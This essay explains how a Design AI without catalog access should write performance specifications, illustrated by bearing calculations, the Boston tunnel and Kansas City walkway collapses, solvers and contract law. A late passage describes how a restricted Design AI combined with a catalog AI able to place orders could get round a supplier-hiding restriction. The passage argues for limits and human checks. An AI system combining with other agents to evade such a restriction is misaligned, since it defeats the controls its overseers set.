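A Design AI that has never seen a catalog must tell the Implementer what to buy, precisely enough that the part works. Engineers at the US Defense Department have had a similar task since June 1994, when the Secretary of Defense ordered them to describe the results they needed and, where possible, leave the methods to suppliers. He wanted lower costs and access to commercial technology. The Defense Standardization Program then published its *Performance Specification Guide* (1995), known as SD-15. The active edition is the *Guide for Performance Specifications* (2009). A companion standard, MIL-STD-961E, *Defense and Program-Unique Specifications Format and Content* (2003), sets the layout of specifications. The Department last amended it in July 2020.

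### Results instead of methods

According to the Defense Standardization Program, a performance specification covers the required results, how to check them, the environment the item must work in, and how it must fit with the parts around it. It leaves out the methods for achieving those results, whereas a detail specification prescribes materials, manufacturing steps or particular parts.

The Defense Standardization Program uses a hose specification as an example of unnecessary detail. The specification called for reinforcement with corrosion-resistant steel wires, with one layer of braid on small hoses and two on large ones. The user needed a hose that withstood a certain pressure, and steel braid may not be the best way to achieve that.

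The table condenses the Defense Standardization Program's comparison of the two kinds of document. The verification row comes from *Comparison of Performance and Detail Specification Content*, an older table of the same type.

| Subject | Performance specification | Detail specification |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | May require a property such as corrosion resistance, or ban a hazardous material | Often names the material |
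| Processes | Usually leaves them to the maker | Often fixes temperatures, times and steps |
| Parts | Requires no specific parts | Names the fasteners, cables and components |
| Interfaces | Gives the form and fit needed to connect with other items | Much the same |
| Reliability | Gives minimum figures and the conditions in which they apply | Often requires a design already known to be reliable |
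| Verification | More testing of function, and often a greater need to inspect the first item made | Sometimes more visual inspection |

Form and fit appear in both because they describe the rest of the machine. A bearing that doesn't fit the shaft is useless, however long it would have lasted. A Design AI asks for a 25 mm bore because that is the size of the shaft, and for an outside diameter of at most 65 mm because that is the room available. It should ask for an outside diameter of exactly 62 mm only if the machine already has a 62 mm hole for the bearing.

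The same reasoning allows a performance specification for an engine to name the fuel. The Defense Standardization Program accepts this even when a detail specification defines the fuel, because the engine has to run on that fuel. It doesn't accept a requirement that the engine be made of certain materials.

Product names are also most likely to reappear in interface requirements. One of SD-15's model requirements is for a truck with room to mount a particular navigation unit. It cites six installation drawings by number and names the company that made them, Litton Industries. That is sensible for a government buyer who already owns the unit. People briefing a Design AI should give the unit's size (about 26 × 31 × 20 inches), weight (317 pounds), bolt pattern and power supply, but leave out its maker.

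A document with both performance and detailed design requirements counts as a detail specification. The Defense Standardization Program says a specification for a kit usually ends up in that class because one or more of its components have a specific design solution. A Design AI's forty part requirements should be judged just as strictly, since one copied product description undoes the restriction for that part. The Program also says that most industry standards contain detailed design requirements, alone or mixed with performance requirements, so an AI that cites one for convenience may import somebody else's design choice.

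Detail specifications are sometimes the better choice. Someone who worked with makers of simple components argued that these products were easier and cheaper to check against detailed requirements, and the Defense Standardization Program agreed that building to a drawing was the best approach for some items. A plain steel spacer is one such item, and the Design AI can draw it without knowing who sells spacers.

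SD-15 differs from this arrangement in assuming that requirement writers know the market. The Defense Standardization Program calls for a market analysis before anyone defines a requirement, partly to find out what ranges of performance are currently possible. It also tells writers to ask, among other things, whether a requirement is necessary, achievable and verifiable. A Design AI can make a reasonable attempt at judging necessity and verifiability. To judge achievability, it has only the anonymous property ranges that people chose to give it, so it will sometimes ask for parts that nobody sells. The Implementer therefore still has to do a market analysis, but after the requirement is written.

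### The fields, in order

SD-15 calls a document about a single part an item specification, which the Defense Standardization Program describes as covering form, fit, function and the method for acceptance. For a Design AI, these are worth splitting into eight fields so that an empty one is easy to see.

1. Duty. What the part must do, in numbers: the load and its direction, the speed, how often it starts and stops. The Defense Standardization Program insists on quantities because words leave buyers and bidders with different ideas of what they agreed.
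2. Life. How long the part must do it, and what share of parts must last that long.
3. Envelope and mating dimensions. The space available, and the size of everything the part touches.
4. Tolerance. How far a dimension or a property may vary before the machine suffers. SD-15 gives the example of a mandrel (a shaft that holds work in a machine) with a hardness of 60 to 65 on the Rockwell C scale. Both ends are requirements.
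5. Environment. Temperature, dust, water, vibration and chemicals, including whatever the part meets in storage.
6. Failure modes to exclude. The ways in which a part could satisfy the duty on its first day and stop satisfying it later.
7. Verification test. What the Implementer should measure, or what evidence to ask for. SD-15's case is a "rugged" device. Bidders can only guess what that means until the buyer says it must survive a 15-foot fall onto a steel deck.
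8. Permitted relaxation. Which values may give way, by how much, without asking the Design AI.

The military comparison tables have no row for failure modes or permitted relaxations. A government buyer can call the bidder and will probably see the part before it goes into service. The Design AI does neither, so if it doesn't state that the width limit can be relaxed but the load requirement can't, the Implementer has to guess or send the question back.

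The AI should specify no more than necessary in any of the eight fields. The Defense Standardization Program asks authors to describe only what is essential for a "viable, practical, and affordable solution". A limit that the AI adds for neatness can rule out most of a catalog, and the AI will get no sign that this has happened.

### The bearing, worked through

The first example of a functional requirement asked for a bearing to carry a radial load (one at right angles to the shaft) of 2 kN at 1,500 revolutions per minute for 10,000 hours. Suppose the warehouse wants its conveyor to last twice as long. The shaft is 25 mm thick and the bearing must now run for 20,000 hours:

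`1,500 rev/min × 60 min/h × 20,000 h = 1,800 million revolutions`

ISO 281, the international standard for calculating bearing life, relates life to load. For ball bearings:

`L10 = (C / P)^3`

L10 is the life, in millions of revolutions, that 90% of a large group of identical bearings should reach before the metal shows fatigue. The other 10% fail sooner. P is the equivalent load, meaning the steady radial load that would wear the bearing out as fast as the real mixture of forces does. Here the load is purely radial, so P is 2 kN. C is the dynamic load rating, the load at which L10 would be exactly one million revolutions. Rearranging for C gives:

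`C = P × L10^(1/3) = 2 kN × 1,800^(1/3) = 2 kN × 12.16 = 24.3 kN`

So the bearing needs a dynamic load rating of at least 24.3 kN, a little more than either of the 6305 bearings described earlier offers. The original 10,000 hours would have needed 19.3 kN. Because bearing life falls with the cube of the load, doubling the required life raises the required rating by only 26%, whereas doubling the load doubles it. If the real load is 10% higher than the stated 2 kN, the bearing loses about a quarter of its life. The people who brief the AI should therefore spend more effort on estimating the load than the hours.

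C is partly a physical property, since a bearing with more and bigger balls has a higher C, but the number also depends on an industry convention. The industry chose one million revolutions and 90% reliability as the basis for the rating, and makers calculate it from a formula in the standard. If the standard used ten million revolutions, the same bearing would need a rating of 11.3 kN instead of 24.3 kN. The convention also varies with the type of bearing. For roller bearings the exponent is 10/3 instead of 3, so the same duty requires only 19.0 kN. A Design AI that asks for "a rolling bearing with C of at least 24.3 kN" therefore accidentally excludes some roller bearings that would be suitable.

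Purely functional wording avoids all this:

> The part shall support one end of a 25 mm shaft turning at 1,500 r/min under a steady radial load of 2 kN. After 20,000 hours, at least 90% of parts shall still do so, keeping the shaft within 0.05 mm of its axis.

That leaves the type of bearing open, and a system with no knowledge of ISO 281 could write it. Compliance is hard to prove, though. Twenty thousand hours is about 27 months of continuous running. If only 90% of a product's bearings would last that long, the chance that 22 of them all survive is 0.9^22, or just under 10%. So someone who wants roughly 90% confidence has to run 22 bearings for 27 months without a failure. Doubling the load would cut the target to 2,500 hours, but only if the cube law holds, and it would speed up metal fatigue but not the ageing of the grease.

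The load rating exists so that nobody has to run that test. It therefore seems best to make the function the requirement and accept the rating as one way to show that a part meets it. The Implementer can even convert the hours to kilonewtons, since they already have the standard and the catalog. The finished requirement might read as follows, with illustrative values where none were calculated above.

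| Field | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Duty | Support one end of a horizontal shaft; steady radial load 2 kN; no axial load; 1,500 r/min; up to 20 starts a day |
| Life | At least 90% of parts reach 20,000 hours (1,800 million revolutions) |
| Envelope and mating dimensions | Shaft 25 mm; outside diameter at most 65 mm; width at most 20 mm; housing bore to be cut to suit the chosen part |
| Tolerance | Shaft stays within 0.05 mm of its axis at the bearing; fit on the shaft as the part's maker recommends |
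| Environment | 0 to 40 °C; cardboard dust; no washing down |
| Failure modes to exclude | Metal fatigue; grease hardening or leaking; dust getting in; rust; dents from vibration while the shaft stands still |
| Verification test | For fatigue, a dynamic load rating of at least 24.3 kN (ball) or 19.0 kN (roller), or test results for any other type; the maker's figure for grease life at this speed and temperature; a 100-hour run of the first assembly, with temperature and noise recorded |
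| Permitted relaxation | Life may fall to 18,000 hours (23.5 kN for a ball bearing); width may grow to 22 mm; load, speed and shaft diameter may not change |

The housing bore is open on purpose. The Implementer will machine the housing, so the AI has no reason to guess the outside diameter of a part it can't see.

### The ceiling anchors in Boston

On July 10, 2006, about 26 tons of concrete ceiling and steel fell onto a car in Boston's Interstate 90 connector tunnel and killed a passenger. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the collapse to the glue in the ceiling anchors. Its report, *Ceiling Collapse in the Interstate 90 Connector Tunnel* (2007), traces that glue back to an incomplete specification.

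The concrete panels hung from steel rods attached to threaded anchors, which workers had fixed into holes in the roof with epoxy. Gannett Fleming, the firm that designed this part of the ceiling, had wanted undercut anchors, which expand inside the hole and bear directly on the concrete. The project's management consultant, Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff, ruled them out because another contractor had struggled to install them.

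Gannett Fleming then wrote what the NTSB calls a performance-based specification for an adhesive anchor. The firm calculated that no anchor would carry more than 2,600 pounds (11.6 kN), raised the figure to 4,000 pounds to allow for cracks in the concrete, and applied a safety factor of four. An average anchor therefore had to hold 16,000 pounds. The specification also required a resin that humidity and exhaust fumes would not affect, but it contained no criteria for long-term performance.

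Epoxy creeps, meaning it keeps deforming slowly under a steady load. The contractor, Modern Continental, bought an epoxy that Powers Fasteners packaged and marketed in two versions, Standard Set and Fast Set, and received only Fast Set. The two had similar strength in short tests. But when government engineers tested them under sustained load after the accident, the Standard Set anchors barely moved, while Fast Set anchors kept slipping under as little as 1,000 pounds. Both Fast Set anchors loaded to 4,000 pounds pulled out before the 82-day test ended.

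An independent firm tested every anchor in the tunnel by pulling on it with 3,250 pounds of force, 125% of the calculated load. In September 1999, about two months after installation began, a worker noticed that several anchors were coming out of the roof. The contractor replaced the failed anchors using the same epoxy, and the testers raised the pull to 6,350 pounds. More anchors slipped in 2001, a few months after passing the tougher test. A brief pull doesn't measure creep, no matter how strong it is, and the NTSB concluded that a larger safety factor can't compensate for an adhesive that creeps.

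Gannett Fleming's review didn't catch the problem either. It rejected three submissions about the anchors and asked for more information. The fourth contained a draft evaluation report that limited Fast Set to short-term loads such as wind and earthquakes. None of the paperwork identified which version the contractor was using, and Gannett Fleming approved the anchors without finding out. By then, the anchors that later failed were already in the roof. The label on the cartridges didn't mention Fast Set and showed only catalog number 8431, which anyone with the supplier's list could have identified as the fast version.

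The NTSB found that if the contract had required adequate creep resistance, the contractor could have chosen a different adhesive and the accident might not have happened. It also found that Powers, whose Fast Set epoxy had failed creep tests in 1995 and 1996, supplied inadequate and misleading information. Nobody inspected the ceiling after the tunnel opened in January 2003 and before the collapse, the NTSB found. Gannett Fleming disputed the report, according to Automotive Fleet's *NTSB Rules Epoxy Creep Was Cause of Big Dig's Tunnel Failure*.

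Naming a product would not obviously have solved the problem. The Powers design manual printed the same load tables for both versions, so a designer who relied on it could easily have named the wrong one. The specification was also already a detail specification by SD-15's strict rule, since it dictated an adhesive anchor, yet it left out part of the required result.

A life field would have made the gap hard to miss. Suppose the requirement had been to hold 2,600 pounds for 50 years while moving less than a millimetre. That rules out parts that creep too far, without mentioning creep. This is useful because the Design AI doesn't know whether the Implementer will choose epoxy, an undercut anchor or something else, and can't list every way each might fail. The Implementer can then be responsible for naming the ways the chosen part could fail slowly and showing that it would stay within the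 limit.

The verification field has to match the requirement. The NTSB describes two ways of predicting long-term behavior from shorter tests. Engineers can hold samples under several different loads, record how long each lasts and extrapolate, or they can warm the material, which speeds up the same molecular movement, and combine results from several temperatures. The second method predicted that a Fast Set anchor's displacement would grow 3.5 times in a month and 14 times in ten years. Either method would have ruled out the epoxy before installation.

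A Design AI might have done better than the people here. The NTSB found that designers and builders generally lacked an understanding of creep, but the creep of polymers is textbook material, so training on engineering texts should have covered it. The AI would not have had the 1996 test result in which one brand's fast version failed, but apparently the contractor and the designer did not know about it either.

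### A capacitor that meets its specification

The same kind of omission occurs in electronics, usually with less serious consequences. A ceramic capacitor stores charge between thin layers of ceramic, and designers put one next to a chip to steady its supply voltage. Suppose a Design AI's circuit needs about 8 microfarads (µF) on a 5 V supply. The Design AI adds a margin and specifies a ceramic capacitor of 10 µF, rated for at least 6.3 V and no larger than 1.6 × 0.8 mm. The Implementer buys one that meets every requirement.

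Manufacturers state a capacitor's nominal value with no steady voltage across it. The ceramics that fit the most capacitance into a small space, mostly barium titanate, lose capacitance as the voltage rises. They can easily lose half their value or more near their rated voltage, so at 5 V the circuit may have 4 µF. The chip then resets occasionally for no visible reason. A technician who takes the capacitor off the board and measures it will probably find close to 10 µF and put it back.

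The size limit increases the loss, because a smaller capacitor of the same value generally has thinner layers, so the same 5 V produces a stronger electric field in each of them. The type code on the data sheet doesn't show this either, since codes such as X5R and X7R limit how much the capacitance may change with temperature but not with voltage. A better requirement would be "at least 8 µF with 5 V across it, from 0 to 70 °C, throughout five years of use". It lets the Implementer choose a larger part, a higher voltage rating or two capacitors side by side.

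### What a catalog number includes for free

Naming a catalog number secures even the properties nobody wrote down, which a parametric requirement can miss. An engineer who reorders the capacitor that worked in the last product gets the same behavior at 5 V, even if nobody on the team has heard of the effect. Some older voltage regulators stayed stable partly because of the small electrical resistance inside the tantalum capacitors used with them. If someone substituted a ceramic capacitor with the same capacitance and voltage rating, the new part looked as good or better on paper, but it had almost none of that resistance, and the supply could start to oscillate.

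A detail specification has this advantage when it requires a known reliable design. The advantage is limited because the maker can change the product without changing its part number. Specifying a part number also keeps the product's bad properties along with its good ones, as with 8431, where every cartridge contained an epoxy that crept.

A Design AI has to do without that inheritance, so its requirements will be longer than a purchasing department is used to, and they will still have gaps. One quick way to look for gaps is to give the finished requirement to a second engineer and ask for the worst part that satisfies every line. For the Boston anchors, that part is a glue that passes a pull test at first but fails the next year. For the first version of the capacitor requirement, it is the smallest capacitor with the lowest permitted voltage rating. For the bearing in the table, it might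 be one that arrives without grease, since the requirement forbids the grease to harden or leak but doesn't specify who must add it.

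## Choosing the actual part and answering for the choice

After the Design AI writes its requirement for the conveyor bearing, the Implementer searches the catalogs for one to buy. They discard every product that breaks a hard limit, check how each remaining one would affect the parts around it, compare price and delivery, and record the reason for the final choice. Engineers already do most of this when they pick parts for their own machines. Here, though, the Implementer works within limits set by the Design AI, which has never seen a catalog.

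People who search by hand tend to stop at the first part that works. In *Advantages in Using a Stock Spring Selection Tool*, Paredes, Sartor and Masclet (2022) describe how designers estimate a few dimensions, look for catalog springs within them, and calculate how each one would behave. This is so tedious that a designer who finds a usable spring usually keeps it until the end of the project. Paredes and colleagues wrote a program that does these calculations for every spring in a catalog of about 5,000 in under ten seconds.

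For a clamping pin on an industrial robot, the program found a spring with a compressed length of 11.4 mm, compared with 36 mm for the hand-picked one. This comparison overstates the program's advantage, because the engineers made a short spring their goal only in the second search. The program's spring was also about 5% stiffer than the specification allowed. When the program gave more weight to staying within the limits, it chose a spring with a compressed length of 17.5 mm, so the extra stiffness saved about 6 mm. A Design AI can't know that such a trade-off exists, but the permitted relaxations in its requirement may let the Implementer make it.

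### Five bearings for a 25 mm shaft

The requirement allows an outside diameter of up to 65 mm and a width of up to 20 mm, and a ball bearing needs a load rating of at least 24.3 kN to last the required 20,000 hours. The obvious standard type is the 6305. SKF rates its snap-ring version at 23.4 kN, and 123bearing's *Deep groove ball bearing single row 6305-2RS-C3-SKF* (2024) lists the same rating for a version with seals on both sides. Either would last about 17,800 hours, 11% less than required.

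Other makes have higher ratings. Schaeffler's 6305, described earlier, is rated at 23.8 kN. A newer version from its FAG brand is rated at 26.5 kN with the same outer dimensions, according to csapagy-bolt.hu's *6305-C FAG*. A wider bearing does not help, since the 24 mm one in 123bearing's *Deep groove ball bearing single row 62305-2RS-SKF* (2024) has a lower rating than the 17 mm ones. The extra width mainly makes room for more grease.

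| Bearing | Size (mm) | Load rating (kN) | Calculated life (hours) | Against the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKF 6305 with snap ring | 25 × 62 × 17 | 23.4 | 17,800 | 11% short |
| SKF 6305 with seals | 25 × 62 × 17 | 23.4 | 17,800 | 11% short |
| Schaeffler 6305 | 25 × 62 × 17 | 23.8 | 18,700 | 6% short, but within the permitted relaxation |
| FAG 6305-C | 25 × 62 × 17 | 26.5 | 25,800 | Long enough, but the listing mentions no seals |
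| SKF 62305 with seals | 25 × 62 × 24 | 22.5 | 15,800 | Too wide and 21% short |

Four of the five are 6305s, and the longest calculated life among them is 45% longer than the shortest. If the drawing had specified only "6305", whether the conveyor met its target might have depended on who filled the order.

The load rating is only one of the hard limits. Seals rub, so the sealed SKF bearing has a limiting speed of 7,500 r/min, compared with 16,000 for the snap-ring version. Both limits are far above the conveyor's 1,500 r/min, but a 10,000 r/min spindle would rule out the sealed bearing. The conveyor runs in cardboard dust, so the Implementer who prefers the FAG bearing needs either a sealed version with the same rating or a separate seal in the housing.

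The Implementer next checks the mating parts. The FAG bearing needs a shaft shoulder at least 32 mm in diameter and a housing shoulder no more than 55 mm across. The corner where the shaft meets its shoulder can have a radius of at most 1.1 mm. The Design AI drew the shaft before anyone had chosen a bearing, so if it drew a 30 mm shoulder, the drawing has to change. The snap ring on the SKF version sticks out beyond the 62 mm outer ring, so the Implementer should also check it against the 65 mm limit.

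Prices are worth comparing only after that, and the comparison should include any extra work a part requires. A cheaper open bearing may cost more overall than a sealed one if somebody has to cut a groove for a separate seal. Delivery time may also decide the choice if one bearing is in stock and the other takes two months to arrive.

Suppose the warehouse has a contract with a distributor that stocks only SKF, and the Implementer wants a sealed bearing. The 6305 is 0.9 kN short on one load rating. The 6306, the next size up, needs a 30 mm shaft, which changes the bore of the pulley and of everything else on the shaft. The 6405, from a heavier series, has the same 25 mm bore but is 80 mm across and needs a larger housing. A shortfall of less than 4% therefore means redesigning either the shaft or the housing, neither of which the Implementer may change alone.

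The SKF bearing falls 0.1 kN short of even the relaxed limit of 23.5 kN that the specification permits. This shortfall is almost certainly harmless, because nobody knows the load on a conveyor that precisely. The Implementer should still ask for a concession rather than assume it, because an Implementer who ignores many small shortfalls in one machine will eventually ignore one that matters. Before asking, they should look at other makes and types. A roller bearing of the same size would probably exceed the 19.0 kN required of that type comfortably, though it may need a separate seal and more careful alignment.

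The record of the choice can be short, but it should give the product, the figures that qualified it, anything added to make it suitable (here, a seal) and the runner-up. If the maker discontinues the bearing in eight years, whoever replaces it will know that the conveyor needed less than 26.5 kN and that the seal was required.

### Letting a solver search the catalog

Checking one bearing by hand is easy, but a drone's motors, battery and propellers all depend on one another. A constraint solver can search them together. People give it the candidate products for each part and a set of equations and inequalities, and it finds combinations that satisfy all of them. For a small wheeled robot, one inequality might be:

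`target speed ≤ motor revolutions per second × wheel diameter × π`

A motor that turns three times a second with a 50 mm wheel moves the robot at 0.47 m/s. If the target is 0.5 m/s, the solver rejects that pair, even if the motor is otherwise a good choice.

Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, had GPT-5.5 write the inequalities and a solver pick the parts. They gave the model the task, the available component types and, for each type, the names of the catalog properties, their units and how often each property had a value. GPT-5.5 drafted the physical relationships, compatibility rules and objectives. An engineer then corrected the draft by asking for changes and adding measured values before the solver searched the catalogs.

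Wilhelm and colleagues tried this on a four-rotor drone with eight types of component and on a robot that follows a line on the floor, with seven. The final models had 34 and 61 constraints. They put the number of possible combinations at over 7.73 × 10^10 for the drone and over 2.18 × 10^13 for the line follower. The drone figure looks too low, since eight types with at least 33 candidates each give more than 10^12, but either number is far too many to search by hand. For each robot the solver returned a Pareto front, the set of designs for which improving cost, speed or payload would make at least one of the others worse.

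For comparison, Wilhelm and colleagues gave the same language model the full catalogs and asked it to choose the parts directly. It produced 30 designs, five for each of the three objectives on each robot. The researchers could not verify any of them as feasible under the finalized model, because 23 broke at least one constraint and the other seven used parts with missing data. Many of the drone motors had no listed continuous power, and peak power is a poor guide to whether a motor can keep a drone in the air for ten minutes.

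Zero out of 30 is a poor result, but the test was strict. The finalized model contained assumptions that the direct designs had never had to meet and that competent engineers can disagree about. An expert separately wrote a model of the line follower, and the solver found 69 Pareto-optimal designs under it. Only 29 of them satisfied every constraint in the language model's version, and only 7 of the 34 designs found under the language model's version satisfied the expert's. The models differed most on battery life, because the expert's counted all the energy listed for a battery, while the language model's counted only part of it and allowed for losses.

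Revising the model also changed which parts the solver chose. Wilhelm and colleagues checked the 43 best designs from the fifth version of the line-follower model, the first with all three objectives, against the final version. Nineteen were infeasible, and the final model had better alternatives to the other 24. Later revisions had added drag at the robot's rear contact point, more conservative constants and corrections from earlier physical observations. The solver's guarantee therefore covers only the model that people gave it, and the robot can still fail if they forgot a source of friction.

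This is close to the arrangement for a Design AI, because the language model wrote useful constraints without a product list. It did need the property names and units, but these are fairly safe to share, since knowing that motor catalogs list continuous power doesn't help anyone buy a motor. The figures on missing values reveal slightly more about the market, but they stop the AI from writing requirements that nobody can check against a data sheet. The experiment does not show that an AI with no knowledge of products could do as well, because GPT-5.5's training data presumably included a great many product pages.

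### When parts can be chosen one at a time

A solver can consider the whole machine at once, but an Implementer often wants to order the bearing before anyone has settled on the motor. Monotone co-design, a theory developed by the roboticist Andrea Censi, helps to show when this is safe. It describes each part as a relation between the function it provides and the resources it needs. Briat (2026), in *codesign-mcdp*, the manual for a software library based on the theory, gives an example with three motors:

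| Motor | Torque provided (N·m) | Mass (kg) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Light | 8 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Heavy | 8 | 0.8 | 120 |

For a request of 7 N·m, the relation returns two answers, 0.5 kg at $200 and 0.8 kg at $120. The first is lighter and the second is cheaper, so choosing between them requires knowing how much weight matters relative to price. "Monotone" means that asking for more function never reduces the resources needed.

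The theory also handles parts that depend on each other in a loop, such as a battery that has to power the motors that lift the battery. Suppose a drone weighs 1 kg without its battery and needs 0.2 kg of battery for every kilogram it lifts:

`battery mass = 0.2 × (1 kg + battery mass)`

The solver starts with a battery mass of zero and calculates that a 0.2 kg battery is needed. Including the mass of that battery raises the result to 0.24 kg, then 0.248 kg, and the sequence settles at 0.25 kg. If each kilogram lifted needed more than a kilogram of battery, the results would grow without limit and no battery would be sufficient.

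Wilhelm and Napp (2025), in *Monotone Subsystem Decomposition for Efficient Multi-Objective Robot Design*, prove that a designer can find the Pareto front for a group of parts separately, discard the group's other options, and still reach the best complete machines. This holds when every property that links the group to the rest of the machine always helps in the same direction, such as lower mass or higher torque, and appears only in inequalities.

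The proof starts with any complete design that uses a discarded option. The front contains another option that is at least as good in every linking property, so swapping it in cannot break an inequality or worsen an objective. Wilhelm and Napp used this shortcut to solve, in seconds, a drone problem with 10^25 combinations. But the designer has to keep the whole front, because an Implementer who keeps only the cheap, heavy motor may find later that the battery can't supply enough power to lift it.

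A bearing's bore doesn't meet the condition, because it has to equal the shaft diameter, and neither a larger nor a smaller bore is better in general. The Design AI avoids this problem by specifying a 25 mm shaft before anyone searches for bearings. Among bearings with that bore, a higher load rating, a smaller width and a lower price are each an improvement. The Implementer can then choose a bearing without waiting for the motor, but nobody considers a 30 mm shaft, even if it would make the whole conveyor cheaper.

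Some parts are harder to separate. In *Robot Co-design*, Carlone and Pinciroli (2019) point out that a larger drone frame uses more resources without necessarily making the drone faster, and that software written for a laser scanner can't process camera images. They give every product in the catalog a yes-or-no variable and let a solver search for the best combination. This method allows for such cases, but the search can become much harder to compute. A practical response for a Design AI is to write one joint requirement for parts that can't be separated, such as a motor and its controller, and have the Implementer buy them as a matched set.

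### Who answers for a bad choice

American contract law distinguishes performance specifications from detail specifications, as procurement guides do, though lawyers usually call the latter design specifications. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), the Supreme Court held that a contractor who has to build to the owner's plans is not responsible for the consequences of defects in them. The Federal Circuit restated in *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army* (2025) that the owner's implied warranty covers design specifications, which permit no deviations, but not performance specifications. A key factor in telling them apart is how much discretion the contractor has.

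Sheffield agreed to design and build an Army Reserve center in Maryland for about $21.4 million. The Army's concept drawings showed a stormwater facility at one end of the site, and Sheffield based its bid on a single centralized system, but Maryland required many small ones. Sheffield asked for another $1.8 million, but the court held that the Army had left the design of the system to Sheffield, so the warranty did not apply. Sheffield also had to repay $418,406 the Army had already paid it for the changes.

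The boundary is not always that clear. ConstructionRisk's *Spearin Doctrine Applied to Design Build Contract* (2026) describes a dispute in which the builder Balfour Beatty departed from preliminary drawings supplied by the General Services Administration, the US government's property agency. Balfour said the building needed a thicker base slab and more height for ventilation equipment than the drawings allowed. The decision held that the government had warranted those drawings, even though Balfour was also designing the building. In November 2025, UB Greensfelder (2025), the law firm that had represented Sheffield, asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the warranty covers a concept design.

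If courts applied this reasoning to a Design AI's requirements, they would probably treat the organization that issued them as the owner, since the AI can't be a party to a contract. The Implementer would bear most of the risk of choosing a bad bearing, because the requirement leaves that choice open. The issuing organization would have a harder time blaming the Implementer for the 25 mm shaft. If the limits were so tight that only one product met them, an Implementer could argue that the document was in effect a design specification, even without a part number. The contract can settle this more cheaply by marking each field as the owner's decision or the Implementer's.

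Steel construction has long had a similar handoff. A structural engineer chooses the beams and often leaves the steel fabricator to design the connections between them. This works if the engineer states on the drawings that the fabricator is to design the connections and gives the loads they must carry.

### The hotel walkways in Kansas City

On July 17, 1981, two walkways, one hung above the other, fell into the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 113 people and injuring 186. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) traces the collapse to the connections between the upper walkway's beams and the steel rods that held them up.

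The original drawings showed long rods that ran from the roof through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor walkway, with a nut under each beam to support it. This was awkward to build because somebody had to get a nut halfway up each rod. The fabricator's drawings replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway and another from the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway.

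Suppose each walkway puts a load W on each of its connections:

| Arrangement | Load on the rod at the roof | Load on the nut under the upper beam |
|---|---|---|
| One long rod | 2W | W |
| Two shorter rods | 2W | 2W |

After the change, the lower walkway hung from the upper walkway's beams, which doubled the load on the beams' connections. The change looked harmless, perhaps because the roof carried the same load either way.

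The National Bureau of Standards estimated that the original detail already had only about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code, though that would have been enough to hold the roughly 63 people on the two walkways that evening. After the change, the connections could barely hold the walkways' own weight. When they failed, the most heavily loaded connection was carrying 31% of the load that one built to the code should have withstood.

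*The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) describes how the structural engineers and the fabricator could each believe that the other had done the calculation. Daniel Duncan, who ran the project for the engineers, testified that he had meant the fabricator to design the connections. But his drawings gave no loads for them, and the fabricator took the sketch for a finished design. Duncan then approved the change to two rods without doing the work needed to confirm that it was safe.

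The firms had several more chances to catch the error as they handled the paperwork. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, the engineers asked for a formal change request, but the fabricator never sent one. *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, a case study of the communication between the firms, records that the engineers received 42 shop drawings on February 16, 1979, and returned them stamped as approved ten days later. A technician had checked sizes and materials, and the drawings also had the contractor's and architect's stamps. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2007), the engineer of record, Jack Gillum, blamed a breakdown in communication.

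Gillum also argued that custom entitled him to rely on the fabricator for the connections, but Missouri's Court of Appeals rejected this, as Rechtien recounts. By sealing the plans, Gillum had become responsible for the connections "whether he in fact designs them himself or not". Both men and their firm lost their licenses. The ruling rested on Missouri's statute, but it suggests that an engineer who seals a Design AI's drawings could not blame the AI or the Implementer for a connection nobody had calculated.

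Two shorter rods would have satisfied the requirement "hang both walkways from the roof", so the requirement for each connection should also give the load that passes through it. A fabricator who read "this nut supports one walkway" could have seen that the new arrangement made it support two. The Implementer also needs a rule for which choices they can make alone. They can choose a bearing from another maker if it has the same dimensions. Any choice that changes which part carries a load, or alters a dimension that another part relies on, should go back to the Design AI for a new calculation and then to the responsible engineer.

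### A second AI that knows the catalogs

The Implementer may reasonably ask another AI to search for parts, and circuit designers have already built systems that could do this. Unlike a Design AI, these systems also look up the parts for the circuits they design. In *pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026), a user describes a circuit in ordinary language, and the AI searches a library of real components, reads their data sheets and draws the circuit. Its best model got 90% of 20 test tasks right on the first attempt, and 72% of the hard ones. King and colleagues still do not think it reliable enough to replace expert review.

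*PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) also retrieves candidate chips from a catalog, then uses a fixed program to check the wiring. Starting from real products makes sense because two chips that do the same job may have different pins, so nobody can finish the wiring diagram until somebody has picked the chip. A Design AI that avoids specific products would have to stop at a block diagram with a requirement for each block, leaving much more of the design to the Implementer or the Implementer's AI.

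A Design AI and a catalog-reading AI can together design a machine and identify where to buy every part, even if the catalog AI's replies name no products and so give the Design AI no new information. Drexler's warning about assembling narrow specialists applies here on a small scale. If the catalog AI can also place orders, and a script passes messages between the two, the combined system can do nearly everything that hiding the suppliers was supposed to prevent, so a safety claim that covers only the Design AI is almost useless.

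A constraint solver seems a better choice than a second language model wherever it can do the job. It can search the same catalog, but it returns only combinations that satisfy the inequalities and can't write to a supplier. Where the Implementer needs a language model, perhaps to read untidy data sheets, the model should have no way to order parts, and a person should check each part before approving it. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, reviewed 115 AI systems for chip and circuit design and stress that success on the producer's side doesn't establish that the receiver should accept the result. A person who approves forty parts in an afternoon is probably only checking sizes and materials, as the technician did in Kansas City.

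The Implementer could also show the second AI one requirement at a time, so that it never learns what the machine is for. This would limit what the AI could do with its knowledge of suppliers, but would also prevent it from checking mating parts. A system that has seen only the bearing requirement can't detect that the shaft's shoulder is 2 mm too small, so a person with the full drawing would have to check the fit.

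## What it costs when the designer does not know stock sizes

The conveyor's bearing fell 0.9 kN short because the Design AI specified the load, the life and the shaft without knowing what bearing ratings were available. A designer with a catalog would have seen the gap in advance and might have drawn a slightly different conveyor, but would still have had to accept a bearing that didn't quite match, since nobody makes one for every load.

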